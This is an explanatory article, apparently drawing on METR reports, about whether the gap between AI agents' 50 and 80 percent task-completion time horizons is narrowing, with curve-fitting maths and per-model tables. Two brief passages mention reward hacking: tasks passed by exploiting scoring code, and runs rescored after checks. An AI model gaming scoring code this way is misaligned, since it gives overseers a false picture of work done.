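# Is the gap between the 80 percent and 50 percent time horizons of AI agents narrowing?

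## What the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons measure

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes two versions of it for each model. A model succeeds half the time on tasks at its 50 percent horizon and four times in five on tasks at its 80 percent horizon, which is usually several times shorter. The 50 percent horizon grew from seconds in 2019 to hours in 2026, but that growth doesn't show whether the 80 percent horizon has been catching up, which matters to anyone who hands work to an AI agent.

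The public mostly sees the 50 percent figure. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off, and the best-known version of that chart plots 50 percent horizons. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, can complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but warns that the uncertainty runs from 5 to 66 hours. Because this is a 50 percent horizon, a manager who gives the model ten 12-hour tasks should expect about five failures even if the estimate is exactly right, and has to find out which tasks failed. The 80 percent horizon is more useful for deciding what to delegate, though it may still not be enough. In a note METR published about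 nine months after the original paper, one of the method's main authors points out that certain work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or above, because mistakes in it have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

### The tasks and their human times

METR measures agents. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see what they do. The procedure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and it starts with a collection of tasks. The first collection, TH1.0, has 170 of them from three sources:

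- 97 come from HCAST, a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. In one of them (56 minutes) the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from examples.
- 7 come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.
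- 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote these so that it could measure the oldest models at all. GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer.

Code inside the task environment scores every attempt. When the score is continuous, METR converts it to a pass or fail by comparing it with a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

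Each task also needs a human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for success and for speed. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Two successes of one hour and four hours give two hours, where the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the agents' success better. The exceptions are the SWAA tasks, which METR's own staff timed, the RE-Bench tasks, which each count as a flat eight hours, and 21 HCAST tasks, whose times the researchers estimated.

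The calculation of human time leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as giving up early to move on to a better-paid task. They concede that leaving out the failures probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. The times also come from people new to the particular task. For one repair to METR's own code, a hired expert needed 81 minutes and the code's maintainer needed five.

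Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are too few and too much like METR's own staff. This is a serious problem for interpreting "two hours" in an ordinary company, but less so for comparing the two horizons. If every human time were too long by the same factor, both horizons would be too long by that factor and their ratio would not change. If the factor grew with task length, however, it would inflate the 50 percent horizon more than the 80 percent horizon, making the ratio too large.

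That is a current concern for the second collection. In January 2026 METR replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1, which kept most of the old tasks, added 73 from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53. METR usually dropped or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had an error, or it was easy to pass by exploiting the scoring code without doing the work (reward hacking).

| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
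|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |
| Models with an estimate, January 2026 | 33 | 14 |
| Software that runs the tests | Vivaria, METR's own | Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute |

The human time is an estimate for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1. METR also did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so any series of horizons going back to 2019 has to combine results from the old and new suites.

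In November 2026, METR went beyond TH1.1 with a new round of measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review.

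### From runs to a curve

The agent then attempts each task several times, starting afresh each time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before the runs, staff adjust the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks. Afterwards they check the runs for reward hacking, partly with software and partly by reading them, and rescore where they find it.

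Each task is plotted as a point, with the time a human needs on one axis and the agent's share of successful runs on the other. METR fits a curve to these points, which gives the agent's probability of success at any human time. Similar tasks count for less, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

The curve works in log-odds, which are another way of writing a probability. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. At 50 percent the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. At 20 percent they are −1.39. The method, logistic regression, assumes that the log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

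log-odds of success = slope × log₂(50 percent horizon ÷ human time of the task)

The slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time human time doubles. A hypothetical agent with a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has log-odds of 0 on 60-minute tasks. Its log-odds are 0.6 on 30-minute tasks, or about a 65 percent chance of success, and 1.2 on 15-minute tasks, or about 77 percent. The curve reaches 80 percent at 12 minutes, so METR would publish a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes.

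METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. It runs no separate experiment for the 80 percent horizon, and does not look for a group of tasks on which the agent succeeded four times in five. The curve has two adjustable quantities, the 50 percent horizon and the slope, which together determine the 80 percent horizon. METR's note on limitations says the 80 percent figure began as something of an afterthought, to check whether the main result was robust. It also says that an agent that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole curve and a flatter curve can drop below 80 percent at a shorter task length. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but the note says METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

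The straight line is also an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but that the line holds up fairly well outside that range.

### Two misreadings

The two hours in a 50 percent horizon of two hours are the time a human needs for the task, not the time the agent works. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go code that a person would write in stages. An agent also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

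The other misreading concerns the percentage. An 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes does not promise four successes in five on every 12-minute task. The curve gives an average over tasks that have the same human time and may otherwise have little in common. METR's own example is from the 50 percent side. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about two and a quarter hours at the time. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with one particular two-hour task is therefore probably not facing a coin toss. The agent may be almost sure to manage it or almost sure to fail, and the horizon alone gives no way of knowing which. (The difference between an agent that varies from run to run and one that is uneven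 between tasks becomes important for reasoning models.)

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the curve-fitting correctly, but it mistakenly describes a model's score as based on the longest task the model can complete, which would be a much larger number. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper but completed several tasks of more than four hours.

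### Why there is no 99 percent horizon

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because it could not measure one, though such a horizon would seem useful for work that needs 98 percent reliability.

A 99 percent horizon is hard to measure partly because it would fall on very short tasks. The log-odds of 99 percent are about 4.6, which the invented agent above reaches only on tasks of about 18 seconds or less. METR would need a great many tasks this short, and they are hard to design and hard to time people on. TH1.0 also has a gap near this length, since SWAA tasks stop at 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes.

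More tasks are also needed. According to the note on limitations, each band of human time requires roughly 300 highly diverse tasks, and TH1.1 has 228 in total. Even with 300 tasks and one run at each, an agent with a 99 percent success rate would fail only about three times, making it hard to distinguish from one with a 98 percent success rate.

Broken tasks are the biggest problem. If 2 percent of the tasks had a scoring error that failed every answer, a perfect agent would score 98 percent at every task length, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero. According to the note, the share of faulty tasks should be far below 1 percent. When METR moved to TH1.1, it dropped 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, so the suites have not been near that standard. The 80 percent horizon can still be estimated, because the same 2 percent of broken tasks would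 lower a true success rate of 80 percent only to about 78 percent.

METR also expects higher reliability levels to show a similar trend, since the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. This extrapolation is only as sound as the claim that those two trends match.

### What narrowing would mean

A trend here is a line through the horizons of successive models, plotted against their release dates. Its doubling time is the calendar time the horizon takes to double. For example, a trend that passes one hour in January, two hours in July and four hours the following January has a doubling time of six months.

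The line usually runs only through frontier models, meaning those that had the longest horizon when they came out. Claude Opus 4.6 qualifies because its 12-hour horizon was, according to Lee, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. A model with a ten-hour horizon that came out a month later would not qualify, even though it would have had the longest horizon before Opus 4.6 came out. In its tables, METR counts 17 of the 33 models on TH1.0 as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 on TH1.1.

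Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a good result. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent one. Given a program that crashes, o1 reasons through possible causes before it replies, while GPT-4, from 2023, starts its answer immediately. This training might make an agent more consistent, or it might only extend what the agent can sometimes do. These two outcomes would affect the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons differently.

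The gap narrows when the gap ratio, the 50 percent horizon divided by the 80 percent horizon, gets smaller from one frontier model to the next. Measuring the gap in minutes would be misleading. Suppose the invented agent with horizons of 60 and 12 minutes has a successor with horizons of 120 and 24 minutes. The difference grows from 48 minutes to 96, but the ratio is still 5. A successor with horizons of 120 and 40 minutes would narrow the gap, to a ratio of 3. On a logistic curve, a smaller ratio means a steeper slope. If the ratio kept falling over a run of models, the 80 percent horizon would have a shorter doubling time than the 50 percent horizon.

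Narrowing is thus a stricter condition than greater reliability. The successor with horizons of 120 and 24 minutes is more likely than its predecessor to succeed at tasks of every length. It succeeds at about 88 percent of 12-minute tasks, up from 80 percent for its predecessor, but the gap ratio is unchanged.

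## Calculating the gap and choosing how to express it

The slope of the success curve is enough to calculate the gap ratio. Moving from the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon raises an agent's log-odds from 0 to ln 4, about 1.386, and each halving of human time adds the slope, b. The two horizons therefore lie 1.386 ÷ b halvings apart, and each halving contributes a factor of two:

gap ratio = 2^(ln 4 ÷ b)

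METR's 2025 post *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applies the method to other benchmarks, puts the average slope on the original task suite at roughly 0.6. That gives 1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 halvings, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^2.31, or about 5, times the 80 percent horizon. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.69 and 0.54.

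| Slope b | Odds of success shrink, per doubling of human time, by a factor of | Gap ratio | 80 percent horizon if the 50 percent horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 54 min |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1 h 28 min |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2 h 1 min |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2 h 32 min |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3 h 1 min |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3 h 50 min |

The ratio is much more sensitive to the slope when the curve is flat. Lowering the slope from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the ratio by more than four, while lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8, twice as large a step, raises it by only 0.7. A small error in the slope of a flat curve therefore causes a large error in the ratio. Averages need care for the same reason. Two models with slopes of 0.4 and 0.8 have an average slope of 0.6, which corresponds to a ratio of 5, but their own ratios are 11 and 3.3, which average about 7.

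The formula also gives the slope when the ratio is known. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated time horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio of 10.7 implies a slope of about 0.41. METR attributed the gap to a "flatter logistic success curve" and explained that Opus did relatively well on the longer tasks. The LessWrong forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces METR's statement. One commenter there counted successes on about half of the tasks of 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those of 2 to 4 hours, a pattern that flattens the fitted curve.

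The slope also depends on the tasks. If human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI agent, the curve will be flat no matter how dependable the agent is. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25, because time horizons mean too little when slopes are that low. A slope of 0.25 gives a gap ratio of about 47. Gap ratios from different sets of tasks are therefore not directly comparable, and changing the task suite can change the ratio even if the agents stay the same.

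The scale of slopes taken from the literature also needs checking. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes the 80 percent horizon as the 50 percent horizon times (1/4)^(1/β). This is the same curve, but its slope, β, is measured against the natural logarithm of human time. Dividing the slope per doubling by 0.693 converts it to β, so 0.6 becomes about 0.87. Using 0.6 as β gives a ratio of 10 between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, twice the correct value. Curves other than the logistic give somewhat different ratios, though Hamilton (2026) found that one common alternative gives nearly the same horizons between 20 and 80 percent success.

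### What a constant failure rate would give

The logistic curve allows any ratio above 1. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model that allows only one. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains, as a radioactive atom runs the same risk of decaying in every minute. An agent that gets through a one-hour task half the time would get through two such hours in a row a quarter of the time, and three an eighth of the time. For a task of length t and an agent with a 50 percent horizon of h:

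probability of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving gives t ÷ h = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322. The 80 percent horizon is therefore a little under a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the gap ratio is 1 ÷ 0.322, or about 3.1. As a check, an agent with an 80 percent chance of finishing each of three equal stretches has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 chance of finishing all three, or about 50 percent.

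The best model Ord had to compare was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. He thought this was close enough to 3.1, given the noise. But a ratio of 3.1 corresponds to a logistic slope of about 0.85, well above METR's average of 0.6. Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, conceding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do worse than his model predicted on tasks shorter than their 50 percent horizon.

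The model is still useful as a reference point because it predicts that the ratio between the two horizons stays constant. Its only adjustable quantity is the half-life. If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, the horizons at 50 percent, 80 percent and every other success level double every seven months. A steady rise or fall in the ratio would count against the model.

A ratio above 3.1 is weaker evidence against a constant failure rate than it first appears. Ord notes in a footnote to the original paper that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, and that averaging over them produces a curve with a longer tail. If an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and two hours on the other half, its 50 percent horizon over the whole set is about 56 minutes and its 80 percent horizon about 16. The ratio is 3.5, although the failure rate is constant within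 every task. More variety among tasks pushes the ratio higher. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic success curve with a ratio of 4 or more could arise in this way. METR's typical ratio of 5 could therefore mean either that agents tend to fail early in a task or that the suite mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length.

### Ratio, hours or months

The gap between the two horizons can also be measured in hours or in calendar time, and the same data can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

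METR's usual chart makes the connection visible. Its horizons run up a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height, so the two trends appear as two rising lines. The vertical distance between them is the gap ratio, counted in doublings. The horizontal distance is the calendar lag, meaning how long the 80 percent horizon will take to reach today's 50 percent horizon:

lag = log₂(gap ratio) × doubling time of the 80 percent horizon

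If the 50 percent time horizon is 5 times the 80 percent horizon, the gap is 2.32 doublings. The 80 percent horizon therefore lags by about 16 months if horizons double every seven months, and by about nine months if they double every four. If the doubling time shortens equally for both horizons, the lag shrinks while the ratio stays the same.

The agents in the next table are invented. The later ones all have a 50 percent horizon ten times that of the earlier one and come from a period when horizons double every four months instead of every seven.

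| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Gap ratio | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | 1 h | 12 min | 5 | 48 min | 16 months |
| Later agent, same slope | 10 h | 2 h | 5 | 8 h | 9 months |
| Later agent, flatter curve | 10 h | 1 h 40 min | 6 | 8 h 20 min | 10 months |
| Later agent, steeper curve | 10 h | 3 h 20 min | 3 | 6 h 40 min | 6 months |

The difference in hours grows in every case, even for the agent with the steeper curve. For the difference to fall below the original 48 minutes, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would need an 80 percent horizon of more than 9 hours 12 minutes, which puts the ratio of the two horizons below 1.09. Almost any period of rapid growth will widen the gap on this measure, so it is unsuitable for answering the question.

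The lag shrinks in every case, including the one where the curve became flatter. Real models show the same conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 3.9, at the long-run trend's seven-month doubling time, gives a lag of about 14 months, the figure Ord gives. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 10.7, at the four-month doubling time that METR thought possible for 2024 onwards, also gives a lag of about 14 months. The ratio rose by a factor of 2.7 between the two models, but faster growth kept the lag about the same.

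The ratio is the better measure of whether agents have become more dependable relative to the length of tasks they can complete. It depends only on the slope, so it can be calculated for a single model without a trend or forecast. The lag also depends on how fast agents are improving overall, so it can shrink even if the slope stays the same.

The lag is useful for planning. Suppose a company finds that the current best agent completes its two-hour tasks about half the time, and wants to know when to expect four successes in five. It has to convert the ratio between the horizons into months, and the result depends heavily on the choice of trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the 50 percent horizon a doubling time of 196.5 days over the full series since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023. If the 80 percent horizon grows at the same pace, a ratio of 5 means a wait of 15 months on the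 longer series and 10 on the shorter. The lag is a forecast, so it will be wrong if growth in the 80 percent horizon speeds up or stalls in the meantime.

### What the two doubling times imply

If the ratio between the two horizons stays constant, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50 percent horizon does. Kwa and colleagues compare the effects of horizon length and doubling time using OpenAI's o1, which had a 50 percent horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, an AI system would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years. On the same assumptions, a constant ratio of 5 puts the 80 percent horizon about 1.4 years behind the 50 percent horizon. A difference between the two doubling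 times would matter much more, because its effect accumulates.

Write D50 and D80 for the doubling times of the two horizons in days. Each day the 50 percent horizon completes 1/D50 of a doubling and the 80 percent horizon completes 1/D80 of one. The ratio between them therefore changes by the difference:

daily change in log₂(gap ratio) = 1/D50 − 1/D80

If the two doubling times are equal, the change is zero and the ratio stays constant, whether it is 3 or 11. If D80 is shorter, the change is negative and the gap narrows, and if D80 is longer, the gap widens.

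Kwa and colleagues fit lines to models released between 2019 and 2025 and estimate that the 50 percent horizon doubles every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204. The 80 percent horizon is growing slightly faster, so the gap, measured as the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon, is narrowing. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio changes by 1/207 − 1/204, or about −0.00007, per day. Over six years the 50 percent horizon doubles 10.59 times and the 80 percent horizon 10.74 times. The difference of about 0.16 doublings multiplies the ratio by 2^(−0.16), or about 0.90, so a ratio of 5 would fall to about 4.5. At that rate the ratio would take about 38.5 years to halve.

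The ratio would halve within six years if the doubling time were about 189 days for the 80 percent horizon and 207 for the 50 percent horizon, a difference of only 18 days. Kwa and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the 50 percent figure. Errors in the two estimates are probably partly correlated, since both come from the same runs, but a difference of three days is far too small to be strong evidence of a trend in the ratio. An earlier version of the same paper, which Ord quotes, had 212 days for the 50 percent horizon and 213 for the 80 percent. With those figures, the ratio would rise by about 3 percent over six years.

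The difference in days between the doubling times can mislead on its own, because the formula subtracts their reciprocals. Doubling times of 207 and 204 days lower the ratio by 10 percent in six years. Doubling times of 131 and 128 days, which are closer to the pace since 2023, also differ by three days but would lower it by 24 percent over the same period.

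## The two horizons for each model, 2019 to 2026

The 80 percent horizons below come from a table in Wikipedia's *METR* article, which lists both of METR's horizons for models from GPT-2 through February 2026. The 50 percent horizons can be partly checked against the list for a dozen models that METR published when it introduced TH1.1. Wikipedia's figures match in all 17 places where the two lists overlap. The gap ratios are calculated from the horizons.

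Rounding makes the ratios for older models imprecise. Wikipedia gives GPT-4 an 80 percent horizon of one minute on TH1.0, which could mean anything from 30 to 90 seconds, so the ratio between its two horizons could vary by a factor of three. Where rounding alone could shift a ratio by more than 1, the tables show a range. The main tables cover frontier models, and each uses a single suite.

### Frontier models on TH1.0

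| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon, TH1.0 | 80 percent horizon, TH1.0 | Gap ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 s | under 0.5 s | above 3 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 s | 2 s | 3.4–6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 s | 10 s | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 1 min | 3.6–10.9 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 1 min | 5.6–17 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 2 min | 3.7–6.2 |
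| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Jun 2024 | 19 min | 3 min | 5.3–7.8 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22 min | 5 min | 3.9–5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 30 min | 5 min | 5.4–6.8 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41 min | 6 min | 6.2–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min | 15 min | 3.7 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 21 min | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 1 h 49 min | 15 min | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 27 min | 5.1 |
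| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

For most of this period the two horizons grew together. The clearest comparison is between GPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), because rounding barely affects their ratios of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon. From the first model to the second, the 50 percent horizon grew about 93-fold and the 80 percent horizon about 90-fold, and the ratio went from 3.6 to 3.7. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *metr time horizons now 10x year* remembered the two as having "moved in lockstep".

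The two horizons did not rise in strict proportion, though. The 50 percent horizon was more than 6 times the 80 percent horizon for OpenAI's o1 and 3.7 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two months later. In July 2025, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took the 50 percent record from o3, but its 80 percent horizon was six minutes shorter than o3's. Comparing only a few models can therefore show the gap either widening or narrowing. It doubled in five months over the three models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Grok 4, then shrank by a third in one month from Grok 4 to GPT-5.

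METR's revisions also change the figures slightly within the same suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded the values METR gave when GPT-5 came out. The 50 and 80 percent horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, and 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3. The ratios are 5.5 and 4.6, compared with 5.1 and 4.5 in the table, so a difference of a few tenths between two models is not meaningful.

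Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. Its 50 percent horizon was two thirds longer, but its 80 percent horizon was five minutes shorter, at 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described that as about what older models managed, and it is exactly GPT-5's figure on this suite. Between August and November 2025, the 50 percent record more than doubled, while the record-holder's 80 percent horizon did not change.

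### Models that never led

The table includes only models that set a record 50 percent horizon, and this selection could produce a wide gap by itself. METR's estimates contain some error, and a model is more likely to set the record if METR overestimates its 50 percent horizon. If METR doesn't overestimate its 80 percent horizon by as much, the ratio between the two comes out too high. The models that did not set a record are a useful comparison.

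| Model | Release | Suite | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Gap ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | TH1.0 | 6 min | 1 min | 3.7–13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | TH1.0 | 7 min | 2 min | 2.6–5.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | TH1.0 | 2 min | 25 s | 3.5–6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | TH1.0 | 5 min | 56 s | 4.8–5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | TH1.0 | 18 min | 4 min | 3.9–5.3 |
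| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | TH1.0 | 1 h 19 min | 16 min | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | TH1.0 | 1 h 26 min | 21 min | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | TH1.0 | 32 min | 4 min | 7.0–9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Jun 2025 | TH1.0 | 40 min | 9 min | 4.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | TH1.0 | 45 min | 7 min | 5.9–7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | TH1.0 | 2 h 2 min | 21 min | 5.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | TH1.0 | 58 min | 12 min | 4.8 |
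| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | TH1.1 | 4 min | 29 s | 7.1–9.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | TH1.1 | 3 min | 37 s | 4.0–5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | TH1.1 | 1 h 41 min | 17 min | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | TH1.1 | 1 h 41 min | 19 min | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | TH1.1 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 |

Among the 2025 models on TH1.0, the median ratio is 4.9 for the seven that never led and about 5.3 for the six that did, so selection explains little of the typical gap. It may explain more of an extreme value such as Claude Opus 4.5's, which is due entirely to one unusually high estimate.

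The table is also evidence against a simple link between capability and the gap. DeepSeek-R1-0528, with a 50 percent horizon of half an hour, had a wider gap than GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was four times as long.

### Frontier models on TH1.1

METR's estimates on the newer suite begin with GPT-4.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon, TH1.1 | 80 percent horizon, TH1.1 | Gap ratio (arithmetic) |
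|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 34 s | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 min | 57 s | 5.7–6.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Jun 2024 | 11 min | 1 min | 7.0–23 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 19 min | 3 min | 5.3–7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 20 min | 2 min | 7.8–13.7 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 38 min | 6 min | 5.8–7.0 |
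| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 43 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
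| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least about 4 |

The table includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because they tie at 3 hours 57 minutes. The Claude Opus 4.6 row shows the values METR published after a correction in March 2026. The rows above it that METR had already published in January still show their earlier values, and the rows for models METR added in February may too.

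On this suite, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon was between 5 and 7 for most models up to mid-2025, slightly higher than on TH1.0. From o3 onward it rose unevenly, from 5.0 to 10.3 in ten months. Over that time the 80 percent horizon nearly tripled, from 24 minutes to 70, while the 50 percent horizon grew sixfold.

The two horizons can rank the same models differently. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly identical 80 percent horizons of 43, 41 and 42 minutes, but their 50 percent horizons ranged from just under four hours to more than five. Opus 4.5 set a new record at 50 percent, the measure most people look at, although its 80 percent horizon gave a buyer who needed four successes in five no reason to prefer it.

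These records hold only among the models METR has measured. In its tracker, METR cautions against treating the results as a complete list of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a measured horizon. Wikipedia's table ends before April 2026, when METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the change of suite did to each horizon

METR ran several models on both suites, which makes it possible to see how far the gap depends on the tasks.

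| Measure and suite | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, TH1.0 | 56 min | 94 min | 86 min | 138 min | 173 min | 289 min |
| 50 percent, TH1.1 | 60 min | 121 min | 101 min | 214 min | 237 min | 320 min |
| 80 percent, TH1.0 | 15 min | 21 min | 21 min | 27 min | 32 min | 27 min |
| 80 percent, TH1.1 | 10 min | 24 min | 17 min | 32 min | 41 min | 42 min |
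| Gap ratio, TH1.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| Gap ratio, TH1.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 |

The 50 percent horizons of all six models rose. The 80 percent horizons changed in both directions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by a third, from 15 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by more than half. The gap widened for five of the six models and narrowed for Opus 4.5, whose gap of 10.7 on TH1.0 was evidently due in part to that set of tasks. METR reports, however, that its 50 percent estimates for the two older GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent.

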